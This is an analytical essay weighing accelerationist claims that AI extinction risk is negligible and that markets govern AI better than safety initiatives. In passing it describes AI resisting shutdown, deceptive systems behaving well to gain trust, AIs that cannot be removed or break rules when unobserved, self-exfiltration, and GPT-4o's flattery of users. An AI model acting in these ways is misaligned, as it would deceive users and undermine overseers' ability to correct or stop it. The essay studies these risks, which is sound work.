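# Is existential risk from advanced AI negligible, and do free markets handle it better than safety initiatives?

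## What the claim says and how its two halves differ

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and they oppose most restrictions on its development. Their opponents think that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone or take control of the world from people, and that companies and governments should slow down, or at least take special precautions, before anyone builds one.

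Accelerationists give these opponents two answers. The first, the risk claim, is that advanced AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity. The second, the market claim, is that even if it could, competing firms and their customers would contain the danger better than regulation would.

*Existential risk* means the chance of human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a hundred million people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. The argument is mostly about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *Loss of control* means that a powerful AI acts against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop it, which people fear will happen if alignment fails.

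Assessing the market claim also requires two terms from economics. *Market discipline* is pressure on a firm to be safe that comes from customers, investors, insurers and rivals rather than from rules. An *externality* is a harm that an activity causes to people who are not involved in it, such as factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. Market discipline works best where the people at risk are also the people who pay the firm, but extinction would also kill everyone who is not a customer.

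Either claim can be true while the other is false. Let p be the probability of an existential catastrophe if competition alone governs AI. Let q be the probability if people also adopt some *safety initiative*, meaning a deliberate effort to reduce AI risk beyond what buyers demand. The risk claim is that p is close to zero. The market claim is that p is smaller than q. If, for illustration, p is 10% and q is 15%, the market claim is true and the risk claim is badly wrong. If p is one in a million and q is one in ten million, the risk claim is true by most people's standards and the market claim is false.

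A good argument that AI has no desires of its own would support the claim that the risk is negligible, but would leave open whether markets or regulators handle danger better. A good argument that regulators are slow or corruptible is relevant only to that second question. Somebody could also accept that regulation would lower the risk and still prefer open competition, because they think faster progress is worth the extra danger. That is a view about how to trade risk against benefit, and it needs its own defence.

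### What accelerationists wrote and what a critic reported

The familiar two-part wording comes from the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both effective accelerationism (e/acc) and its usual opponents, in the December 2023 Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres supported the risk claim with a quotation from Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Verdon had given an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability". Torres quoted no one for the market claim, but wrote that most accelerationists are libertarians who "would say" that the free market is by far the best way to reduce such risks, if they exist.

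The phrase "would say" shows that this is a reconstruction of what a libertarian accelerationist ought to think. The reconstruction is probably fair, but the version now in common use presents it as something accelerationists actually claim.

The founders' own statement covers both points in less detail. On 10 July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in which they derive the movement's aims from thermodynamics and evolution. They hold that competing, highly varied markets find and use what is valuable better than top-down control does. They argue that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system and that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy. They consider letting the free market find uses for a new technology much better than "fear-mongering". But they do not estimate the probability of extinction, and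 they argue only that markets get value out of technology, not that markets avert disasters. A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that markets, even if good at finding profitable uses, are also good at avoiding rare, ruinous ones.

Two people can both assign a low probability to "existential catastrophe" and have different events in mind, which complicates Verdon's claim that the risk is near zero. Beff writes that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and he expects intelligence to move into machines in order to spread to the stars. According to Torres in Truthdig, Verdon wants to minimise existential risk to "life itself, as a whole". By that standard, a future full of thriving machines and empty of people might count as a success, although it would be human extinction under the definition above. Torres adds that many longtermists (people who give great moral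 weight to the far future, and who supply much of the worry about AGI) also welcome some kind of posthuman successor, so the gap between the camps is narrower than Verdon suggests.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closer to stating both halves himself. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", since AI is code that people own and control and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also argues that AI regulation will follow the pattern of alcohol prohibition, in which sincere reformers ("Baptists") demand rules and self-interested firms ("bootleggers") get rules that shut out their competitors. Even if he is right about regulation, it does not follow that markets would handle the risk better.

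His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), presented the two ideas together that same month. According to its summary, the podcast *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023) explains both why the free market should decide AI's future and why AI won't destroy the world.

### From a Twitter joke to Washington

E/acc started as a joke, motivated by a grievance against AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a rough transcript of an audio discussion from early 2023, the founders recall that a handful of people, twenty at most, talked on Twitter at three or four in the morning and bonded over mocking both. The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism. The word "accelerationism" comes from an older body of thought,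 associated with the philosopher Nick Land, about capitalism and technology speeding up until they transform society.

The grievance was about power. In the same discussion, bayeslord traced part of e/acc's origin to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the fragility of civilisation. In bayeslord's loose paraphrase, Bostrom's remedy was a world government with global surveillance and predictive policing. People with worries like Bostrom's were gaining money and political influence, and bayeslord found that more unsettling than the technology. This helps explain why the founders have spent at least as much effort attacking central control as defending the safety of AI.

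Verdon announced the movement as Beff Jezos in May 2022. He later admitted that it was a bit of a "shitpost", as Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. ChatGPT's success late that year brought AI risk to the general public's attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI".

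E/acc grew as a reaction to all this. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles. Andreessen was tentative at first. In the discussion on diyhpl.us he said he was not sure he was a "full effective accelerationist", but that he wanted much faster growth after fifty years of stagnation. Beff agreed with that description. Andreessen's essay on AI followed in June and his broader "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October. In November OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within a week, and some commentators read his return as a victory for the accelerationists. In December *Forbes* revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos.

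At that point the movement had no obvious party affiliation. In one post, Tan called it "nonpartisan" and himself a moderate Democrat. Xenogothic quotes the post with some amusement in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), since accelerationists of the older school had long suspected e/acc of being centrist. Asparouhova mentions an informal Twitter poll in which supporters split about evenly between left and right.

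That changed in 2024, when Andreessen switched his support from the Democrats to Donald Trump's campaign after disputes with the Biden administration over cryptocurrency, antitrust and tax. After Trump won, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of deregulation, and Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name. It is difficult to say how much the movement itself contributed to deregulation, because venture capitalists had other reasons to want lighter rules.

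The American right as a whole did not adopt e/acc either. In an August 2025 conversation for NonZero Newsletter (2025), the writer Robert Wright and Joe Allen, of the pro-Trump programme *War Room*, discussed a backlash within Trump's movement against technology companies and the conservative case for regulating AI. But the original arguments stayed in circulation. a16z reissued the Andreessen podcast on 5 January 2026 with a new summary that recommends "open markets rather than regulation". In a 2026 interview on Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon was still debating doom, the centralisation of power and the merits of a pause.

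### Why "markets or safety initiatives" is not a clean choice

Accelerationists usually contrast the market with government regulation, but regulation is only one kind of safety initiative. A company policy binds a single firm, which might test a model before release, or sell online access while keeping the model's trained parameters private. In an industry agreement, several firms accept the same limit so that none loses customers to the others by being careful. A law binds every firm within a country's jurisdiction, and a treaty binds governments. The 2023 pause letter covered three of these levels. Its signatories asked the labs to stop together voluntarily, asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not, and called for new auditing and certification systems.

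Some of these measures are also market behaviour. A company that voluntarily pauses the training of a model has adopted a safety initiative, but it is also a private firm deciding what to make and when to sell it. Its managers may fear a catastrophe, or a scandal that would drive away customers, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

Liability also blurs the line between free markets and safety initiatives. A rule that developers must pay for the harm their AI causes is a law that courts enforce, but it need not prescribe how anyone builds an AI. Each firm can decide how much to spend on safety, knowing that it must pay for any harm. An economist with strong free-market views could therefore consistently favour liability and oppose licensing.

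The founders of e/acc also object to some voluntary restrictions, not only to government action. In the 2023 discussion, Beff called for an end to regulation and told AI developers to stop "neutering" their models, although a lab that restricts its own product is using the freedom he defends. But Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that both founders say they support alignment work, which Bayeslord calls "reliability engineering" and considers valuable. They consistently object to a small group deciding for everyone, whether in a government ministry or a San Francisco lab.

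A fair test of the market claim therefore has to compare competition with and without a particular measure. The answer could easily be different for liability than for a licensing agency or a worldwide ban.

### Four combinations of answers

Because the claims are separate, a person can accept both, reject both, or accept only one.

| | Markets would do better | Safety initiatives would do better |
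|---|---|---|
| **The risk is negligible** | Verdon, Andreessen, most of e/acc | Many critics in AI ethics, with present harms in mind |
| **The risk is real** | bayeslord and Vitalik Buterin, each in part | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bengio, others who want a pause |

People who accept both claims or reject both get nearly all the attention. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on the problem for decades, wants an outright ban on AGI development. Signing the extinction statement of May 2023 commits a person only to the view that the risk is real and leaves open what to do about it. The company leaders who signed went on competing with one another.

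People in AI ethics fit the table less neatly. They study harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology writer Molly White argues that effective altruism and e/acc both put a thin philosophical gloss on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. She writes that their shared assumption that AGI will arrive soon makes it easy to draw attention away from people AI is hurting today. Critics of this kind tend to distrust the industry to govern itself, but over present harms, and most have not taken a position on whether markets would prevent an extinction they do not expect.

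The view that the danger is real and that markets would handle it better is the hardest to attribute to a named person, yet it is the only view in which the market claim bears on preventing extinction. Bayeslord comes near it in the discussion on diyhpl.us, arguing that if a few companies hold very capable systems while the rest of civilisation stays weak, anyone who builds such a system for "nefarious purposes" gains a huge advantage. If capable models spread widely, everyone adapts and the advantage shrinks. This is a serious argument about misuse by people, but it is less clear that it covers an AI that escapes human control. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the danger seriously and proposes "defensive acceleration" (d/acc), which would specifically speed up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation. He shares e/acc's suspicion of central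 power but does not trust undirected competition to produce the right technologies.

### Where the sides part

On the risk claim, people disagree first about what would make an AI dangerous. Andreessen thinks it would need something like a will to live, while his opponents think competence in pursuit of a badly chosen goal would be enough. They also disagree about the burden of proof. Andreessen asks what observation would falsify the fear of AI, and calls the fear unscientific because he hears no answer. People who want a pause reply that the first unmistakable observation might come too late to act on. Finally, people disagree about how low the probability must be to count as negligible. Two people who both put it at 1% could disagree about whether that is negligible next to the benefits of AI or intolerable.

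The market claim depends on how firms behave under pressure. Managers have a reason to be careful if their company would bear the cost of a catastrophe early enough, through lost customers or higher insurance premiums, but much less of one if most of the harm would fall on outsiders or come only when nobody is left to sue. Competition might push developers to sell safety as a feature, or to cut safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead. Having many AI systems under different owners might keep a dangerous one in check, as e/acc supporters expect, or make it more likely that somebody builds one.

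Finally, the market claim depends on how well governments would handle the risk. Andreessen expects them to hand the industry to its largest firms, and bayeslord fears a surveillance state that nobody could dismantle. Experiments on AI models will not settle these predictions because they are about politics.

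## The accelerationist case that AI will not destroy humanity

Andreessen and Verdon have made most of the accelerationist case that the risk is negligible. Andreessen thinks that people who fear AI misunderstand what a machine is. Verdon thinks they reason badly about probability, and that physics gives him better grounds for optimism than they have for fear.

### Does a dangerous machine have to be alive?

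Billions of years of evolution made animals fight to survive. AI has no such history, which is why Andreessen calls the fear of killer AI a category error. He considers the idea that AI will develop a mind of its own and reasons to kill us a "superstitious handwave." According to Fortune (2023), he thinks AI may be the most powerful technology in history, but that it is still only a "technical development" that responds to prompts.

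He is right that people often lend AI human motives. Resentment and ambition helped our ancestors compete with one another, and there is no obvious reason why software should have either. But his conclusion also requires that only a living thing with evolved drives can pursue a goal against our wishes. A chess program is not alive, does not care whether it wins, and was never given an instinct to protect its queen. It still protects her because it would be more likely to lose without her. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual argument for loss of control, which applies the same reasoning to survival. An AI cannot finish its task once somebody has switched it off, so a capable one might resist without any fear of death. This argument could be wrong about the systems companies actually build, but the fact that they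 are not alive does not refute it.

Andreessen's own language makes it hard to settle the matter by definition. He promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". The critic Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, calls this a bait and switch, because Andreessen gives AI human virtues when he describes its benefits but treats it as mere code when he describes its dangers. If "compassionate" is shorthand for how the tutor behaves, as Andreessen could reply, then "wants to kill you" can also be shorthand for behaviour, and the question is what the system will do.

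The argument also leaves out some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish AI that pursues its own goals from accidents and deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to help design a pathogen. In Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, Andreessen accepts that people can use AI for bad things, as they can any tool, and recommends using AI to develop defences. That might work, but it depends on whether defenders can move as fast as attackers, and the toaster comparison has no bearing on that.

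### Asking for the chain of events

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon says he asks people who expect AI to kill everyone to set out the events that would lead there as a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves from state to state with some probability for each move. He also asks them to give a good probability for every transition. Very often, he says, at least one transition is highly unlikely or breaks the laws of physics.

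Stories tend to feel more believable as they gain detail, but each added detail that must be true makes the whole story less likely. If a disaster requires ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the disaster is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already done roughly what Verdon asks. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, he split the danger into six steps, starting with whether anyone could build sufficiently capable systems by 2070, and gave them probabilities between 40% and 95%. Their product is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These are his own judgements and could be far off, but they show that doing what Verdon asks need not produce an estimate near zero.

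Multiplying many steps gives the right answer only if every step is necessary and there is a single route to disaster. Suppose a route has four steps, each with a 40% chance once the previous one has happened. The probability of the whole route is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Now suppose there are four such routes:

- an AI with a badly chosen goal escapes control
- a terrorist group uses AI to design a pathogen
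- automated weapons turn a crisis into an all-out war
- governments and companies hand so many decisions to AI that people cannot take them back

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.0256)⁴, or almost 10%.

The routes would not be independent, since they might all begin with the same event, such as somebody building AGI. If they share that first 40% step and are otherwise independent, the total is 0.4 × [1 − (1 − 0.064)⁴], or about 9.3%, which is close to the total for fully independent routes. If they all succeed or fail together, the total falls back to 2.6%. A step can also be unnecessary. For example, one of a route's four steps might be that the AI copies itself out of its developer's data centre, when it could do the same damage with access the developer has already given it. That route then has three steps and a probability of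 6.4%.

Verdon does not apply this test to his own fears. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that one of the biggest existential risks is the concentration of AI in very few hands, especially if governments and the companies that control information work together. He considers this much more likely than anything in *The Terminator*. In the 2026 interview on Manifold, he describes how it might happen. A world government forms, takes over the top research labs, persuades the public that ordinary people cannot be trusted with AI, and uses its single AI to manufacture consent for whatever it wants. He gives no probability for any of these steps. His evidence is that people who get too much power have done horrible things before. This is a reasonable worry, but it is the kind of argument from history that he does not accept from his opponents.

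Verdon believes the risk of AI escaping human control is negligible, but he takes seriously the risk of people using it to dominate everyone else. A permanent dictatorship run with AI would also be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, because humanity would lose its prospects for good. So he does not really believe that existential risk from AI is negligible.

### Does chaos rule out a p(doom)?

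When Fridman asked Verdon for his *p(doom)*, his estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, Verdon declined to give one. His main reason was that small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially in a chaotic system, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. If the error doubles every month, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself in twenty months. Civilisation is at least as complicated as the weather, so Verdon thinks nobody can say how likely a particular future is, and he added that anyone who could would be rich from the stock market.

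Chaos makes detailed forecasts impossible, but we may still be able to predict broad outcomes. A meteorologist can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day two years from now, but can say that July will probably be warmer than January. Verdon compares the future to Google's "quantum supremacy" experiment, in which a quantum computer produced strings of digits whose individual probabilities were too hard for ordinary supercomputers to calculate. Yet physicists knew the overall statistical pattern those probabilities should follow, and used it to check the machine.

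A better reason to distrust p(doom) is that there are no similar past cases to estimate it from. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because there have been millions of crashes, but nobody has seen a civilisation build AGI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in a 2024 essay, adding that forecasters also have no tested theory to derive the risk from. They concluded that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy because they rest on personal judgement.

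But if nobody can estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity, it could be 30% as easily as 0.001%, so accelerationists can't claim that it is close to zero. Verdon's refusal to give a number is hard to reconcile with the "zero or near zero probability" that Torres quotes from him in Truthdig at about the same time. Unpredictability undermines forecasts of the benefits just as much. Andreessen's essay, as published by a16z, calls the development and spread of AI a "moral obligation", which makes little sense unless he can predict that it will turn out well. Verdon also said that the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely, in the same interview in which he appealed to chaos.

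Verdon also thinks that high estimates come from anxious people. He argues that we evolved to notice dangers, so neurotic people imagine one bad future after another and forget how many other futures are possible. This may be partly right, but how likely each future is matters more than how many there are. Bias can also lower estimates. Verdon told Manifold that he had to be a "slightly insane" optimist to start his chip company, and people who start AI companies probably need some of the same optimism.

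### Machines that do not care and fears that come true

In the same 2026 interview, Verdon argues that present-day AI systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence". He says they start up without memories, read notes like the hero of the film *Memento*, do some work and shut down. He thinks people who fear them are picturing greedy humans who have to protect themselves from others.

The film *Memento* is an odd example. Its hero cannot form new memories, but he uses notes and tattoos to hunt a man for revenge, and he kills people. Notes can preserve a goal even when the person pursuing it forgets. A machine can also cause trouble without having the goal of running forever. Even if it runs for only an afternoon, it can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so resisting shutdown would still serve its goal.

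Verdon grants that this could change, and that machines that valued their own persistence would come into conflict with people who wanted to unplug them. But he also says in the same conversation that every system tries to maximise its persistence, and that this is how complexity arises. If that is true, AI may be an exception for now but should not remain one. Companies also have a reason to end the exception, because an assistant that remembers its work is more useful, and Verdon wants everyone to own a personal AI that keeps learning.

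His other argument on Manifold is that people who dwell on doom make it more likely. He calls this *hyperstition*, a belief that helps make itself true, and describes several ways it could happen. Researchers who worry about terrible viruses start experimenting with similar ones, and one leaks from a lab. A company that worries about hacking trains its model to hack, which is how Verdon explains Anthropic's dispute with the US government over its Fable and Mythos models. People who talk about bombing data centres give future machines a reason to see us as enemies. He says the doomers also described AGI so vividly that the heads of AI companies decided it would be an enormously valuable product.

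This is partly plausible, since worries about safety did motivate founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies now compete to build the technology their founders worried about. It is less clear that such worries caused the recent boom. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and faster development then made more people worry.

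Fear also prevents accidents. Verdon illustrates the anxious mind by imagining a water bottle at the edge of a table. It might fall and soak the cameras, so you want to do something about it. The sensible response is to move the bottle. Programmers who worried about the year 2000 fixed their software, and little went wrong. Whether a warning causes or prevents the harm depends on how people respond, so we cannot tell from hyperstition alone whether to keep quiet. Hyperstition is also no reason to think the risk is small. If worried people could cause a catastrophe by mistake, then a catastrophe is possible, and ambitious or careless people could presumably cause one too.

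### What thermodynamics favours

Verdon's most ambitious argument starts from physics. Living things capture *free energy*, energy available to do work, and turn it into heat. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it, which he calls "dissipative adaptation". Verdon's notes extend this idea to intelligence, which helps living things find energy, and then to companies and capitalism. He infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that capture more energy. He concludes that civilisation is heading towards greater size and intelligence, and that we should help it get there.

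The word "exponentially" refers to a precise result. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, the probability of a process divided by the probability of its exact reversal is e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat the process releases and k is a constant. A process that releases a lot of heat is therefore almost impossible to undo, which is why nobody sees ash turn back into a log. But the formula only compares a process with its own reversal. Judging which of two different futures is more likely also requires knowing how easily the system can reach each of them, which the formula does not provide for civilisations.

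England warned in a 2015 paper that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true", according to a reader who quotes the paper in a comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that traces e/acc's claim to his work. In Truthdig, Torres calls the theory highly speculative and points out that England does not apply it to economics.

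Even if the physics did apply to civilisations, it would favour whatever captures the most energy, which need not be humans. When Fridman raised the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks' argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans, Verdon accepted that AI development is an evolutionary process. He replied that for now people keep running the AIs that are useful to them, and that it was not clear that pure AI would displace humans working with AI. Thermodynamics does not support this hope about markets, because the principle would favour machines if they used energy more effectively than people.

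It also does not follow that we should want what the universe favours. Torres says that Verdon commits a fallacy any philosophy undergraduate would recognise by inferring what ought to be from what is. A reader of Beff's notes made the same objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer. The doctor explains that her death is the "will of the universe" and spends the appointment describing how the nutrients in her body will feed younger organisms.

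Verdon replies, in effect, that we have no choice. He told Manifold that nobody has the power to stop progress and that people must "accelerate or die", because those who slow down will lose out to those who do not. This is a serious practical argument against one country pausing alone. But later in the interview he says the world is far more steerable than most people think, and he claims his movement helped steer American policy away from over-regulating AI. If a few people on Twitter could do that, others might be able to slow AI down.

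### A future without people

Verdon hopes for what he calls a symbiotic outcome. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people will most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside other AI systems that have no connection to biology.

Steve Hsu, the host of *Manifold*, asked Verdon what he would say to people who do not care how wonderful our successors are if humans disappear. Verdon said he understood, because evolution made us want our genes and ideas to survive, but that we have to consider all the competing forms of life impartially. He thinks that humans who stay as they are will gradually become unfit and die out. The alternatives are to change our biology quickly or merge with machines, and there will also be purely synthetic minds. He expects all of these to happen and is "at peace" with them.

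A reader commenting on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another LessWrong post, thinks critics smear Verdon when they claim he would accept an AI that murders everyone. The reader says Verdon doesn't expect this to happen, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less than a world with more. But that loss of value would not deter an AI unless it had some reason to care about it. Beff's notes have a similar gap. They dismiss the worry that unconscious "zombie" intelligences might replace us by claiming that conscious ones would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether consciousness helps a machine gather energy.

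This attitude to replacement extends beyond e/acc. Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, says many technology leaders believe that digital post-humans will replace us and that this is progress. Verdon's near-zero estimate may leave out a gradual handover to machines, so it may not reflect the chance that our grandchildren will be alive.

### Sceptics who are not accelerationists

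Many people who are not accelerationists also doubt that AI will kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who considers the claim very unlikely and speculative. She does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion from the nearly opposite premise that machines cannot care about anything.

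In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products and people have to change how they work, which happens slowly in places like hospitals, where mistakes can do serious harm. An AI would normally have to do well on small tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a system that followed instructions as literally and destructively as the AI in some doomsday stories would fail early. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, because people can restrict what a very capable system has access to, monitor it and shut it down, even if they cannot be sure that its goals are right.

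This case rests on the observable behavior of companies and governments, not on what AI is made of. It is weakest where a developer gives a new system wide access before outsiders have tried it, for example by having it write the code for its successor. A deceptive system might also behave well on small tasks to get bigger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that researchers can work on. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk but do not claim that its probability is near zero.

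They agree with Verdon that confining AI to a few trusted developers would be a mistake, because it would concentrate power and leave society brittle. But they do not share his hopes of rapid expansion into space, and they see a large role for government in gathering evidence about AI's risks and strengthening society's defences. They think AI is likely to remain a normal technology partly because of regulation in areas such as medicine, so an accelerationist who relies on that conclusion while campaigning against such rules weakens the argument for it.

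Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, holds a view closer to Andreessen's. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals. He also argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good model of the physical world. He still held this view in 2026, after leaving Meta to start a company working on an alternative. His record of predictions about language models is mixed. In 2022 he predicted that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but language models were soon answering such questions correctly.

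LeCun may be right about language models, but he expects other kinds of machine to surpass us eventually. Like e/acc supporters, he is enthusiastic about open models and dislikes rules on research, though he accepts regulation of products. Smarter machines do not frighten him, because he thinks engineers can build them to pursue the objectives we give them, within guardrails the machines cannot override. That would protect us only if engineers knew how to specify the right objectives and guardrails, and if everyone who built a powerful system used them. Bengio and Hinton, who understand the technology as well as he does, doubt that anyone knows how to specify them yet.

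## The accelerationist case that markets make AI safer

Guardrails like those LeCun describes protect people only if companies have a reason to build them well. Accelerationists think customers give them that reason. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon predicted that the market will select for AIs that are more reliable, safer and better aligned. He thinks the market will do this far more efficiently than heavy-handed rules that the biggest AI companies write for their own benefit.

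### Breeding machines like dogs

Verdon thinks buyers are now selecting AI the way people bred wolves into dogs. Over thousands of years, people fed and bred the animals that were friendly and useful, and drove away or killed the ones that bit. He suggests thinking of a neural network as alive while somebody is running copies of it. People run the networks that are useful to them, and those networks earn money, so their developers improve them and rivals imitate them. After enough rounds, most of the AI in use should do what people want, even if no official ever defined what that was.

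This argument is convincing for ordinary defects. A programmer whose AI assistant keeps breaking working code will notice within days and can switch to another that afternoon. The developer will see the cancellations and has a strong incentive to fix the fault.

But breeders can only select for traits they can see. People who found flat faces charming bred pugs and French bulldogs, and many of those dogs struggle to breathe. Customers likewise choose an AI by how its work looks to them, which is usually but not always a good guide to how useful it is.

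Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, agrees that competition is driving the evolution of AI, but expects the result to be bad for humans. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's argument that natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI meets all three conditions because companies offer different models, they build new models by modifying or imitating old ones, and some models gain more users than others.

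Hendrycks then looks for traits other than usefulness that would help an AI spread, such as being hard to remove. Suppose a company has two AIs that do equally good work, but one is easy to switch off and the other runs half the company's daily operations. When managers want to cut back, they will drop the first. If this happens in thousands of companies, the AIs that remain will tend to be the ones people can't switch off, although nobody wanted that.

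Weak scruples could also help an AI spread. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that one told "don't break the law" can do, and it can also break the law for profit when it won't be caught. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help the AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. He compares such an AI to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat them both.

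The argument about scruples is weaker than it looks, because having more options doesn't always attract more customers. A bank that could steal its customers' deposits has more options than one that couldn't, but people prefer the second. An AI that reliably obeyed the law might outsell its rivals for the same reason, but only if buyers could tell that it did.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The systems that replaced it learn for themselves, and even their developers do not fully understand how they reach their answers. Hendrycks admits that companies have some economic incentives to make models safer, but he thinks the demand for performance has outweighed them. An accelerationist could reply that customers made a good trade, since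 the new systems do far more and have not caused a catastrophe. People did lose a way of checking how the systems work, though so far they have seldom needed it badly.

Verdon hopes that humans working with AI will remain competitive with AI working alone, but Hendrycks expects that to last only for a while. He writes that mixed groups often make better decisions than a single expert, but that adding toddlers to a jury of adults does not improve it. He also expects AIs to take over the development of new AIs, which would give people less say over what the next generation is like. This differs from Verdon's example of dogs, which never chose which puppies to breed.

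### When flattery sells

Hendrycks also correctly predicted in his paper that training could produce a "yes man". Developers train models by rewarding answers that people judge to be right, so when people are wrong, they reward the model for agreeing with them.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then its main model. In screenshots that users posted, it praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and congratulated someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI started withdrawing this version on 28 April. It later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other rewards that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the version before its general release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had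 no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway.

Accelerationists can fairly count this as a success. A company shipped a bad product, and customers mocked it. The company withdrew it within days without any regulator telling it to, and few government agencies could have acted as fast.

But customers had also caused the problem. The model had learned to flatter from their ratings, and their approval in the trials had outweighed the testers' doubts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes competition of this kind as "survival of the most addictive". The flattery was corrected because it was crude enough for people to laugh at, and a model that flattered more skilfully might have kept its good ratings.

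Later evidence suggests that many users do like flattery. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Flattering answers made people more certain that they were right and less willing to reconcile, yet people rated those answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many customers protested that it quickly restored the old model for paying users. The restored model was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and people missed it for various reasons, including their affection for it.

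Customers reward flattery when they rate an answer they have just read, but some of them punish it when they see what it did to somebody else. Which pressure on the company is stronger depends partly on how easily people can recognise the fault.

### Who pays for a mistake

Verdon also argues that self-interest makes AI more reliable. He says that whoever deploys an AI system is liable, or should be, for what it does. A hospital that has to compensate patients when its software misses a tumour will want reliable software, so a developer who hopes to sell to hospitals has to provide it, without any official needing to understand how the software works.

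Fridman asked Verdon about a proposal by Bengio, Hinton and others that companies and governments should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Verdon found the figure arbitrary. He thinks companies will spend whatever it takes to reach the reliability their customers demand. He also expects independent auditing firms to appear without a law requiring them, because customers will want proof.

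A private auditor is useful to the public if its income depends on being right. A good precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers backed in the 1890s to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. The insurers lost money when buildings burned down, so they had reason to want accurate tests, and buyers came to look for the laboratory's mark. Credit rating agencies are a bad precedent. The banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so an agency could lose business by being strict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

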